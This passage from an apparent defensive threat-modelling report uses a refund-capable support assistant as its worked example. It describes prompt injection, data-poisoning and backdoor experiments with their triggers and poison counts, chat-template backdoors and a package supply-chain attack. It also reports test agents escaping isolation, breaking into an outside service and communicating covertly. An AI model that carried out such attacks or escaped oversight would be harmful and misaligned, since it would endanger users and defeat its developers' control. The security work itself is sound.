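| Poisoning | Alters training data, stored documents or user feedback | Old tickets, help pages, ratings |
| Insider | Misuses legitimate access, or makes a damaging mistake | Document editors, developers, cloud staff |
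| Known vulnerabilities | Uses an existing flaw in the software or network | An unpatched server |
| Credential stealing | Obtains someone's login by phishing or malware | A developer's cloud account |
| Exploiting security mechanisms | Gets past protection that is missing or badly configured | Weak authentication on the document store |
| Reverse engineering | Takes apart a model on the user's device | None, since the model runs on a server |
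| Malware | Runs a malicious program on a device or in the network | A staff computer |
| Side channel | Infers secrets from timing, power use or similar traces | Other tenants of the shared cloud |

The strategies overlap. An insider is a person and malware is a tool, so one attack can involve both. The supply-chain attacker introduces a flaw into a component, whereas the attacker who uses known vulnerabilities finds one that is already there. Moia and colleagues acknowledge that some threats can take several routes, but they rate each for only one. If the support team expects a different route, it can't simply copy the rating.

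They also distinguish three forms of interaction. A one-shot attack needs a single crafted prompt, a multi-turn attack needs two or more interactions, and an indirect attack reaches the model through its infrastructure, dependencies or sources of information.

"One-shot" describes the successful attempt and leaves out any failures before it. "Multi-turn" is also broad. Moia and colleagues apply it both to an attacker who gradually shifts the context of a conversation and to one who copies a model by collecting its answers to many separate questions. Making the support assistant start afresh every few messages would hamper the first attacker but not the second.

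### Attackers who adapt

An attacker may also know about the defences. Suppose the support team buys a filter that blocks suspicious emails and tests it on a published collection of prompt injections. The test shows how well the filter blocks attacks written without knowledge of it. Defences that do well against a fixed set of attacks can fail once attackers adapt to them, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found for defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

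Vassilev and colleagues count knowledge of the defences as part of white-box knowledge, and they recommend testing every new defence against attacks designed for it. They describe how one group of researchers designed attacks for 13 published defences of pre-LLM machine-learning models and got round all of them.

Each entry in the threat model should state whether the attacker knows that a defence exists, knows how it works, or can see its decisions. If the filter sends an automatic rejection, the fraudster can keep rewording the email until the rejections stop. If it passes suspicious emails to a person without notifying the sender, the fraudster learns less from each attempt.

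### Tiers of attacker for weight theft

Budget matters most when the attacker wants the weights themselves. RAND sorts operations to steal them into five tiers of operational capacity:

| Tier | Typical operation |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Opportunistic work by professionals |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
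| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

Each tier includes all the abilities of the tiers below it. After interviewing 32 experts, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from password guessing to armed break-in, and scored each method's feasibility for each tier from 1 to 5. Eight of the methods are probably beyond the first three tiers but feasible for OC4 or OC5. The experts largely agreed about the less capable attackers and about the seriousness of insider threats, but they were much less certain about methods specific to AI, such as extracting a model through its interface.

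Each score estimates the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with ordinary security, so an attacker who tries repeatedly is more likely to succeed. The score reflects the most capable member of the tier, even in a mixed tier such as OC3, which contains hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. RAND warns against estimating feasibility from the price of an attack, because a state that has already built its tools pays far less each time it reuses them.

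RAND wrote about frontier models, whose weights fill terabytes and are therefore hard to copy unnoticed. The support company's model is likely to be much smaller, so it can't count on that protection. The base model is free to download, so a thief has no reason to steal it. The company has to protect the fine-tuned version and the customer details it may have memorised. A criminal group or a resentful employee could plausibly try to steal those, but it's implausible that a state would make the theft a top-priority operation, so OC3 seems a reasonable upper limit.

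The tiers apply only to theft, and the report leaves out data poisoning and most prompt injection. An amateur who could never reach the weights may still get the assistant to issue a refund. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the same tiers to a company's technical know-how, some of which can leak in a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The support company's refund rules and system prompt could leak just as easily.

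### The support assistant's attackers

The team can now describe the attackers it has to consider. An attacker may fit more than one description. For example, an outsider who steals a developer's password gains most of what an insider has. Someone who steals the model's weights has a separate row because the theft changes what the attacker knows.

| Attacker | Knowledge | Access | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
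| Outsider | Black-box; grey-box if they identify the base model | Can send emails and read replies; can practise on the public base model | Operation |
| Customer | As for the outsider, plus how real orders and refunds work | Can also rate replies, and so influence the monthly retraining | Operation, and development through retraining |
| Supplier | White-box for the base model, or full knowledge of one library or service; little about the refund rules | Can change a component before the company installs or updates it; the cloud provider's staff may reach the running machines | Development and operation |
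| Insider | Grey-box or white-box, depending on the job; often knows the system prompt, refund rules and defences | Can edit documents, code, training data or settings, within the limits of the job | Development and operation |
| Weight thief | Any class before the theft; white-box for the fine-tuned model afterwards | Has a private copy to query without limit or monitoring; cannot issue refunds with it | Development, operation and retirement, wherever copies of the weights remain |

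## Find the threats: checklists and methods

The team has drawn its trust boundaries and described its attackers, and must now work out what those attackers could do at each boundary. A team that only brainstorms may list just the attacks its members have read about, and a checklist can prompt them to consider others. The checklists STRIDE and PHANTOM-B are short enough to memorise. The support team can try them on the boundary most exposed to strangers, where a customer's email enters the model's context (the text the model reads before it answers).

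### STRIDE at the email boundary

Each letter of STRIDE stands for a kind of threat, and the team asks how each kind could occur at a given boundary. Moia and colleagues reinterpret the letters for LLM systems:

| Letter | Reading for LLM systems | At the email boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone poses as a legitimate user, developer or administrator to gain access and misuse the model | A fraudster forges a customer's address and asks for a refund on that customer's order |
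| Tampering | Someone alters training data, stored documents, the model's inputs or outputs, or the environment it runs in | A customer hides instructions in the email, or edits the earlier reply quoted beneath it |
| Repudiation | Someone attacks without being discovered, because logging or authentication is missing or inadequate | A customer denies having asked for a refund, and the company has no record that links the email to the payment |
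| Information disclosure | Someone extracts sensitive information from the model by prompting or reverse engineering | An email gets the assistant to repeat an address from an old ticket |
| Denial of service | Someone exhausts the system's resources or floods its interface | Thousands of very long emails use up the computing budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains unauthorised control of the model or of system resources | A stranger's email triggers the refund function |

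A team that looks only for prompt injection can easily miss the edited quotation. Suppose the orchestrating program takes the conversation history from the text quoted in the latest email. A customer could change an old reply so that it appears to promise a refund. The email contains no instruction to the model, so a filter for hostile instructions may let it through. The program could prevent this by taking the history from the company's own copy of the conversation.

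One threat can come under several STRIDE letters. In their analysis of a personal assistant, Moia and colleagues describe an email with a hidden instruction that leads the agent to run malicious code. They file it under tampering, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The support team should enter such a threat once and not spend long choosing the best letter, because the letters are meant to help people think of threats.

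Checking for repudiation often reveals a missing control rather than an attack. Moia and colleagues list a lack of logging in all four of their worked scenarios, although they say it is not itself a threat. Without logs, the support company might see that a refund went out but not which text caused it. It should store each email with the full prompt and the model's output. That log will contain customers' personal details, so the team also has to ask who could read it.

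The adapted definition of information disclosure is too narrow because it covers only information that an attacker extracts from the model. Moia and colleagues go beyond it in their own personal-assistant example, which includes data stolen on its way to the cloud. The support team should also use the term's ordinary meaning and consider, for instance, someone who intercepts the email before it arrives.

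All six definitions also assume an adversary. Suppose an honest customer asks how long she has to return a kettle, and the assistant invents a 90-day period. The company may lose money or a customer, but none of the letters, read this way, would lead the team to expect this error.

### PHANTOM-B at the same boundary

Shostack published PHANTOM-B in July 2026 because he thinks STRIDE may not always cover the threats particular to LLMs. In his view, these threats are inseparable from the way an LLM predicts tokens, and the best available defences are probabilistic rather than reliable. His eight letters apply to the email boundary like this:

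| Letter | What can go wrong | At the email boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The model treats someone's input as instructions | Text in the email leads the assistant to issue a refund |
| Hallucination | The output contradicts facts, mathematics or common sense | The assistant invents a return period |
| Anthropomorphization | People expect the model to behave like a person | The team writes "never refund without an order number" in the system prompt and relies on it as it would on an employee |
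| Non-explainability | Nobody can explain an output that needs an explanation | A customer asks why the assistant refused a refund, and staff can't answer |
| Training issues | The training data is poor, by accident or because someone poisoned it | The assistant applies an expired policy that it learned from old tickets |
| Over-reliance | People accept the output without checking because checking costs time or money | The program pays whatever refund the model's output requests |
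| Missing security engineering | The team neglects ordinary security work | The mail server accepts forged sender addresses |
| Biases | The model treats groups of people differently without good reason | Customers who write poor English get fewer refunds |

Anthropomorphization is perhaps the least obvious item on a security checklist. Shostack worries that it leads developers to trust weak controls. People assume that telling a model not to do something makes that behaviour less likely, as it usually would with a person. He suggests that the instruction may instead make the model give more weight to the forbidden action. This is speculation, and the effect presumably varies between models, but the support team can avoid relying on such an instruction by having the refund function check the order number itself.

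Asking the model to explain its decision does not solve non-explainability. Shostack warns that an LLM will produce a plausible account rather than an accurate analysis of what it did. If the company has to justify a refusal, it needs a record of the policy and order details in the prompt, and preferably a fixed rule that determines the outcome.

Both methods find the hidden instruction. PHANTOM-B lists it by name, while STRIDE splits it between tampering and elevation of privilege. STRIDE also finds the forged sender, the flood of emails, the edited quotation and the missing record. PHANTOM-B covers these only under "missing security engineering", which Shostack calls a catch-all. That entry is mainly a reminder to do the rest of the security work, including applying STRIDE.

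PHANTOM-B adds the invented return period, the unexplained refusal and the biased refunds. All three can happen without an attacker, but an attacker may be able to exploit them. A fraudster who notices that the assistant sometimes invents generous policies can keep asking until it puts one in writing, then demand the promised refund. The team should add this fraud to its list of threats, and may want to pass the bias problem to whoever handles discrimination law.

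In Shostack's example diagram, PHANTOM-B applies only to the front end and the software that runs the model. According to a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he deliberately left out anything that standard security engineering should already catch. A team that uses PHANTOM-B alone therefore has large gaps in its analysis.

PHANTOM-B also leaves out threats to those who train LLMs, because Shostack wrote it for companies that call a model. The support company both trains and calls a model, so the method suits its assistant in operation better than its monthly retraining. The paper includes no trial showing that teams find more threats with PHANTOM-B than without it. Shostack recommends trying it, which is reasonable because the list has only eight questions.

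### What catalogues add

A catalogue describes known attacks in more detail than a mnemonic can. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS groups attackers' methods, called techniques, under the purposes they serve, called tactics. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) reports 14 tactics and 58 techniques, six of them specific to LLMs. Those figures date from April 2025, so a team should work from the live catalogue.

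The tactics help a team think about what an attacker does next. Jedrzejewski and colleagues list prompt injection under four of them: initial access, persistence, defence evasion and privilege escalation. A hostile email could give an attacker initial access to the support assistant. To persist, the attacker would have to get text into something that influences the assistant later, such as the replies marked helpful that go into the monthly retraining.

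The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community, publishes a shorter list of ten threats to LLM applications. Its separate list for agentic applications covers problems such as an attacker redirecting an agent's goal or misusing its tools. The support team needs both lists because its assistant is an agent that can spend money.

The team should record which edition it used, because the numbering changes. In the edition that Jedrzejewski and colleagues used, LLM02 is insecure output handling (passing the model's output to other software without checking it). In the 2025 edition, LLM02 is sensitive information disclosure. "LLM02" alone is therefore ambiguous in a threat model. Moia and colleagues avoid the problem by writing "LLM02:2025".

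Some catalogues take more work than others. Shostack rates ATLAS as hard to learn and hard to use, the OWASP list as easy to learn and moderately hard to use, and his own method, PHANTOM-B, as easy to learn and easy to use, so the ratings are hardly neutral. In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, he praises the depth of resources such as ATLAS but argues that their makers designed them for thoroughness, not for teams in a hurry.

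A list of LLM threats also omits many threats to the software around the model. In their analysis of the mathematics application, Moia and colleagues identify 14 risks and try to match each to the 2025 OWASP list. Six have no match: impersonating a user, spoofing the server, insiders, missing logs, reverse engineering the app, and exploiting software flaws to gain privileges. The OWASP list is specifically about LLM applications, so a team that used nothing else could miss all six.

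A catalogue also cannot include an attack that nobody has reported, or one that depends on how a particular company built its product. Any LLM catalogue will include prompt injection, but not the edited quotation, which works only if the program trusts quoted text. The team should therefore do its own analysis first and then check the catalogues for anything it missed. If it starts with a catalogue, it may stop looking once it has been through every entry.

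### How much of the work a tool can do

Tools could suggest threats automatically before LLMs existed. OWASP's Threat Dragon, for example, lets a team draw a data flow diagram and then proposes stock STRIDE threats. *ThreatForest* (2026) explains that these suggestions depend on the type of each element and on which flows cross a trust boundary. The rules are the same for every product, so they don't account for a refund function being more dangerous than a document search.

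In 2025, Jedrzejewski and colleagues proposed using an LLM instead. Their design, ThreMoLIA, retrieves architecture documents and earlier threat models, adds them to a prompt along with a threat framework, and checks the quality of the result. It is more a plan than a finished tool. In their only trial, they gave ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo a description of one simple application, and its reply was a question about which framework to follow. They did not measure how many threats the model found.

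A year later, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, tested a version of ThreMoLIA that used GPT-5. They ran it on AzureGoat, a cloud application with seven known vulnerabilities, and VulnBank, a banking application with 63. Developers built both with deliberate flaws so that people could practise finding them. The tool received diagrams and descriptions but not the list of flaws. An expert then counted a vulnerability as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable:

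coverage = known vulnerabilities covered ÷ all known vulnerabilities

ThreMoLIA's best configuration covered 65 of the 70 vulnerabilities, or 93%. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies STRIDE by fixed rules, covered 39, or 56%. The difference was greatest for the ten vulnerabilities in VulnBank's AI customer support, a feature much like the support assistant. The best ThreMoLIA configurations found all ten, and Microsoft's tool found none.

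The 93% figure favours ThreMoLIA because, on VulnBank, it combines the results of two prompts that included extra project documentation, whereas Microsoft's tool ran once. With only the basic system description, ThreMoLIA covered 53 of the 70, or 76%, which is the fairer comparison. More documentation did not always help. On VulnBank, coverage rose from 46 to 54 with one additional round of information but was 52 with two.

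Coverage also doesn't measure false alarms, so a tool can score well by producing a long list. Adamov and colleagues relied on an automatic check to remove invented threats and treated the rest as valid. They tested their own tool on only two applications. Both may have been in GPT-5's training data, although the team renamed them to reduce the risk that it would recognise them.

Known vulnerabilities are also a different measure from the threats an expert would list. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models, produced by six LLM-based tools for two applications with biometric login, with four sets of threats representing the work of novices and experts. The tools' threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but the tools performed poorly, especially on expert-level threats. Prompting mattered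 about as much as the underlying model's ability.

The two results are compatible. Flaws in practice applications tend to be well-known types that probably appear many times in a model's training data, while an expert may notice something peculiar to one design. The scoring also differed, because Mollaeefar and colleagues matched threats automatically by the similarity of their wording, which could miss a threat that a tool had worded unusually. The evidence suggests that an LLM is useful for finding common threats but shouldn't replace someone who knows the product.

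Other tests measure narrower skills. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested how well eight models in 52 configurations could classify threats to 5G networks by STRIDE category. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or well enough for reliable threat modelling. Because the categories overlap, putting a threat in the wrong one does less harm than missing it. *ThreatModeling-LLM* (2024) reported recall below 0.30 for earlier LLM tools and above 0.70 for its own. Those figures measure how well the tools matched threats to official security controls for banking systems, so they can't be compared with Adamov and colleagues' coverage.

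People may also trust the suggestions too readily. In a pilot with 41 participants, *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) found that the groups with LLM advice reported more false threats. Everyone who received advice accepted the first answer. But most of them had little security training, which could explain some of the errors. Shostack describes a student of his who called an LLM's diagram "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries, which the class had just discussed.

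The support team could reasonably run an LLM tool after its own session, check each suggestion against the diagram, and delete those that don't apply. If the team runs the tool first, members may spend the session editing the tool's list instead of thinking about the refund function.

### Signs of a poor list, and when to stop

The easiest gap to spot is a trust boundary with no threats listed, which usually means that nobody examined it. In the support assistant, the flow from the document store is likely to be overlooked because the team may trust the company's own documents.

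Another bad sign is a threat with no attacker, such as "data leakage". A customer might trick the assistant into revealing an address, or a cloud engineer might copy the disk, and the company would need a different defence against each. The team can name the attacker when it writes down each threat. For an accident, it should name the cause instead. The analysis needn't begin with a list of attackers. Shostack's four questions start with the system, and in *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he calls an LLM's threat model bad when it opens with assets and likely attackers.

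A list can also be too narrow. If it contains jailbreaks, prompt injection and poisoning but nothing about the mail server or the password for the payment service, the team has analysed only the model and not the rest of the product. A related problem is entries that would suit any chatbot, such as "Prompt injection is possible". That entry meets none of the criteria that Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti propose in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*: a useful description should identify the design flaw and suggest a remedy, argue why the threat matters, and fit the system at hand.

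Adamov and colleagues observe that there is no theoretical limit to the number of valid threats, so the team needs a rule for when to stop looking. Shostack suggests asking whether the team has found at least one threat of each kind. Applied rigidly, this rule would encourage people to invent threats to fill the gaps, so leaving a gap with a written reason should also be acceptable.

For the support assistant in operation, the team has seven places to check, which are six flows across trust boundaries and the outer boundary with the cloud provider. Applying the six STRIDE letters at each place gives 42 questions, and the eight letters of PHANTOM-B for the model bring the total to 50. The team can stop when every question has a specific threat or a one-line reason why none applies, and a pass through ATLAS and the two OWASP lists adds nothing new. For example, the team might rule out information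 disclosure where customers' ratings enter the retraining job, because the button sends only "helpful" or "unhelpful". If someone later adds a comment box, that reason no longer holds, and the team knows which question to reopen.

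## List the threats in development

Before the support assistant starts answering emails, the company downloads a base model, fine-tunes it on old tickets, fills the document store, installs open-source libraries and tests the result. Moia and colleagues list six threats at this stage: training data poisoning, fine-tuning data poisoning, model poisoning, RAG store poisoning, exploited dependencies and fake plugins. All six mainly damage integrity. A team using only this list would miss theft of the tickets or model weights, and anything that goes wrong during testing.

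### Data collection

Anyone who publishes on the web can try to poison a pre-training run. The usual aim is a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and then do what the attacker chose. The attacker needs enough text in the training data but no access to the developer's machines.

Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied how much training data an attacker must poison to compromise a model. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would take about 155,000 poisoned documents of the length used in the study. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough, regardless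 of the size of the dataset.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes at half and double that ratio. Each training set had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random positions, and the researchers ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

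Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The team compared the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

One hundred poisoned documents did not work, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the team resumed training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German in response to a trigger.

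A backdoor that only produces gibberish is a nuisance, but an attacker can't use it to obtain a refund. Souly and colleagues did not test more complex behaviour, or whether the backdoor survives the post-training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore cautions that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex way of stealing data.

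Hu, Hu and colleagues answer part of this in a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs terminal commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's web address. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so the model needs to learn only one fixed command.

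The backdoor survived, but its strength depended heavily on the trigger and the size of the model:

| Model size | Trigger: a file path containing "anthropic" | Trigger: a rare string of characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Each percentage is the share of test prompts for which the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries. A single try succeeds less often, but a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times. The file path is also more worrying than the rare string because it can occur naturally on the victim's machine, whereas the attacker has to plant the string somewhere the agent will read it. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command.

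These figures come from documents that stated the false rule in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note about a routine fix. In most configurations, these documents worked considerably better than sample conversations that showed the behaviour. A filter for text resembling chat transcripts would miss them.

The two studies don't yet show that a few hundred documents can plant a dangerous backdoor. Hu and colleagues needed 100 million poisoned tokens for their main results. They report that some attacks still succeeded when only 0.0005% of the training tokens were poisoned. That is 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, but too few attacks may have succeeded to be worth an attacker's trouble. Both teams also put the poisoned text directly into the training data, so neither tested whether it would get past a developer's filters. However, attack success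 rose with model size, so larger models would be more vulnerable if the trend continues.

The support company can prefer a publisher that documents its training data, and limit what a backdoored model could do with the refund function.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, and a few dozen poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), the poisoned examples paired harmful requests containing a trigger with the single-word answer "Sure", so someone who checked the answers for harmful content would have found none. Between 20 and 50 of these examples taught the model to answer "Sure" nearly every time the trigger appeared.

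*MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger, so there was no suspicious phrase to search for. With 90 poisoned examples, the attack had an average success rate of 91%. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) achieved a success rate above 90% by poisoning 90 of 4,500 examples of refusals (2%).

Adding clean data doesn't necessarily weaken a poisoning attack. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack, and they found the same pattern when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface. A hundred odd-looking tickets are therefore a concern for the support team even if they make up less than 1% of the total.

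In the experiment closest to the support assistant's case, *Pick Your Poison* (2026) used poisoned shopping sessions to train an agent to buy a particular expensive item whenever a user asked for sneakers. A similar backdoor might make the support assistant approve every refund request that mentions a certain product. The trigger would be a normal part of a customer's email, and the refund would look like any other.

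Clean training after the attack removes some backdoors and leaves others. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* found that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another, deactivated the backdoor when run on clean data. Hu and colleagues also applied clean DPO, but their attack's success rate only fell from 92.0% to 91.3%. Both used safety preferences from the same public dataset. Plausibly, such preferences directly retrain refusals, which the first backdoor switched off, but have little to do with terminal commands. The support company shouldn't assume that training on a month of clean tickets will remove a backdoor unrelated to those tickets.

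Published experiments usually let the attacker write both the input and the answer that the model learns from, but a customer of the support company writes only the input. To make the model link an odd phrase to refunds, a fraudster would have to use the phrase in dozens of tickets that ended in a refund, which would take dozens of purchases or several accomplices. A dishonest support agent also writes the answers, and could plant the same link during ordinary work. Souly and colleagues raise a similar concern about outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data, though they say researchers know less about how practical this route is.

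A successful attack changes the weights, so the team can't find it by reading code or documents. If each month's retraining starts from the previous month's weights, a backdoor may carry over. The team should keep an untouched copy of the base model and a dated copy of every training set, so that it can remove the bad examples and retrain from the base model.

### Building the document store

Poisoning the document store is easier to carry out and to undo. The attacker needs to be able to edit a page that the company will import, or add a file to the folder that the import reads. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, so the assistant gives the planted answer only when the search component retrieves the passage, and staff can delete the passage once they find it.

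Moia and colleagues list RAG poisoning as a threat to development, but the use cases they mark as affected (chatbots, applications and agents) are all in operation. The attacker can act months before anyone is harmed. Moia and colleagues cite five publications on the attack, which shows that researchers take it seriously but is little evidence of how often it happens to companies.

The first import is particularly vulnerable because the support company may load thousands of help pages in one afternoon, and nobody will read them all. An employee could slip in a refund policy with a 90-day limit instead of 30, then buy goods and claim under it. Mistakes are probably more common than fraud. An old policy that nobody deleted has the same effect, and an internal page about suspected fraudsters could end up in a reply to one of them. People can also poison the document store through later edits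 once it is live, but this report covers that under threats in operation.

### Suppliers of models and software

An attacker can download the base model the company uses, add a backdoor and publish the result under a similar name. The attacker must also get the company to download the wrong copy, either by imitating the publisher or by stealing the password to its account.

A downloaded model's file format can be dangerous, as well as its weights. Some formats can store program instructions as well as numbers, and Moia and colleagues describe malware that runs when someone loads the model. This malware can attack the developer's computer before the model produces any output, so testing the model's answers doesn't protect against it. The team should choose a format that stores only data and load unfamiliar models on an isolated machine.

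Even a file with genuine weights can carry a backdoor in its chat template. In GGUF, a common format for downloadable models, the template can contain conditions, which *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) used to attack 18 public models. In one case, the backdoor in a web shopping agent activated when the latest message contained the words "Card Number" and "CVV", as a checkout page normally does. Anyone with the original file and the accompanying tool could produce a tampered copy in under a minute. The company should read the template and compare the file's checksum, a short fingerprint of the whole file, with the publisher's.

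Attackers can also get in through ordinary software packages. LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that connects applications to models from many providers, and programmers typically install it 15 to 20 million times a week. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it.

The company's chief executive and chief technology officer reconstruct the attack in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). LiteLLM scanned its own code with Trivy, an open-source security tool. It had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, and its build system ran a compromised one. All the build steps shared one environment, which also held long-lived passwords for publishing releases, so the compromised scanner could read them. The attackers used those passwords to upload their own versions of LiteLLM.

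According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers bypassed the normal release process and uploaded the versions directly to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The malware searched machines for secrets such as cloud keys and database passwords, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that imitated LiteLLM's. Willison's *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (2026) points out that installing the second version was enough to set off the malware, even if no program used the library.

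Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure seems more reliable because PyPI ran the quarantine and splits the time into the wait for a first report and the response to it. Despite its shorter estimate, LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the library during a window of more than five hours to check their systems.

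Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* (2026) explains that people noticed the malware because a bug in it crashed their machines. A more careful attacker might have gone on collecting passwords for days.

Users of LiteLLM's official container image were safe because it specified exact package versions. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. It recommends using lock files, which record each package's version and checksum, and waiting, for example, three days before installing a new release. Waiting would have avoided this attack, but it delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI also advises scanning for known vulnerabilities.

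LiteLLM's second *Security Update* (2026) reports that in May 2026 attackers also published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the JavaScript registry, and two on PyPI, including the official package for calling Mistral's models.

For the support company, a similar attack could expose the password for the payment service. The thief could then pay out refunds without sending the assistant an email or knowing which model it uses. The LiteLLM case also shows that the data flow diagram for development should include build tools and scanners, because they may run in the same environment as the product's passwords even though they never become part of the finished product.

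### Stolen data, stolen weights and insiders

Theft usually leaves the finished system unchanged, so testing the assistant won't reveal it. The company has to check access logs and look for unusual data transfers.

For someone who wants customers' addresses, the old tickets are a better target than the fine-tuned weights. The tickets contain the addresses in plain text, while the model may have memorised only some of them, and extracting those takes many queries. The weights are more useful to a competitor, or to a fraudster who wants a private copy to practise on. Development exposes both because people copy files to prepare data, compare models and fix errors, and each copy needs protection.

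Suppliers may hold copies too. Mercor, a start-up that provides training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed a breach linked to the LiteLLM attack, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes. Reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets were unconfirmed, according to Nolan, but Meta suspended its work with Mercor, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). If the support company pays a contractor to label its tickets, its threat model should include the contractor's laptops.

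Insiders can steal or expose data without using malware. Moia and colleagues mention revenge and money as motives, but some insiders only make mistakes. The team should record deliberate theft and accidental exposure separately because they call for different responses. Limiting each person's access helps against both, while a warning before someone uploads tickets to an outside service will stop only careless mistakes.

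### Testing

Testing can cause harm if the model reaches systems outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's technical report (2026). METR (2026), a research organisation that investigated the incident, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. The attack came from a developer's own agents before release, so a list of attackers that covered only people inside and outside the company would not have included its source.

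The support assistant is far less capable, and its tests don't involve hacking, but the team should still ask what it could reach if it did something nobody had requested. Its test environment uses a dummy payment service, but a developer might leave the real service's password in a settings file, or copy real customers' addresses into the test emails. The assistant could then pay or write to people who don't know about the test. This threat needs its own entry, with the assistant as the source.

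Tests can also give false reassurance. Hu and colleagues compared 4-billion-parameter models on standard benchmarks after pre-training, and the poisoned models averaged 58.5% while the clean ones averaged 58.3%. The poisoned models scored normally because the benchmarks didn't contain the trigger. The backdoor also rarely showed before post-training, because the base model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. A company that tests only the base model it downloads could therefore miss a backdoor that appears after its own fine-tuning. It should test the final version with the same template and functions that customers will use, and even then treat a clean result as only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

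### The support assistant's development threats

The team can now list specific threats in development. Most of them still apply after release, because retraining repeats data collection, fine-tuning and testing every month. Retraining also uses customers' ratings, but the team lists the threat from these under operation, because that is when customers give them.

| Threat | Attacker or cause | Stage |
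|---|---|---|
| Text on the web plants a backdoor in the base model, which later triggers refunds or other actions | Outsider who publishes web pages | The publisher's data collection, before the company downloads the model |
| Old tickets teach the model to approve refunds when a certain phrase or product appears | Support agent, or customers who work together | Data collection and fine-tuning |
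| The downloaded model has altered weights or a malicious chat template | Supplier, or an outsider who imitates one | Choice and download of the base model |
| The model file runs code when a developer loads it | Supplier, or an outsider who imitates one | Choice and download of the base model |
| A compromised package or build tool steals the password for the payment service | Outsider who has taken over the package | Software development, and every later update |
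| The import includes a false refund policy | Insider with editing rights | Building the document store |
| The import includes a confidential or outdated page | Employee, by mistake | Building the document store |
| Someone copies the old tickets | Insider, labelling contractor, or an outsider with a stolen password | Data collection and fine-tuning |
| Someone copies the fine-tuned weights | Weight thief, including an insider | Fine-tuning, and wherever the company stores a copy |
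| A test run pays real refunds or emails real customers | The assistant itself, after a mistake in setting up the test | Testing |

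## List the threats in operation

After release, anyone with an email address can send text to the support assistant and read its replies. Moia and colleagues place 46 of their 52 threats in operation, and 18 of those are different ways to prompt the model. The support team doesn't need a separate entry for each, because many differ only in how the attacker words or disguises the same request. The team can sort the threats by what the attacker reaches: the prompt, the material the model reads, the functions it can call, the data inside the system, the computing budget or the model file.

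### Through the prompt

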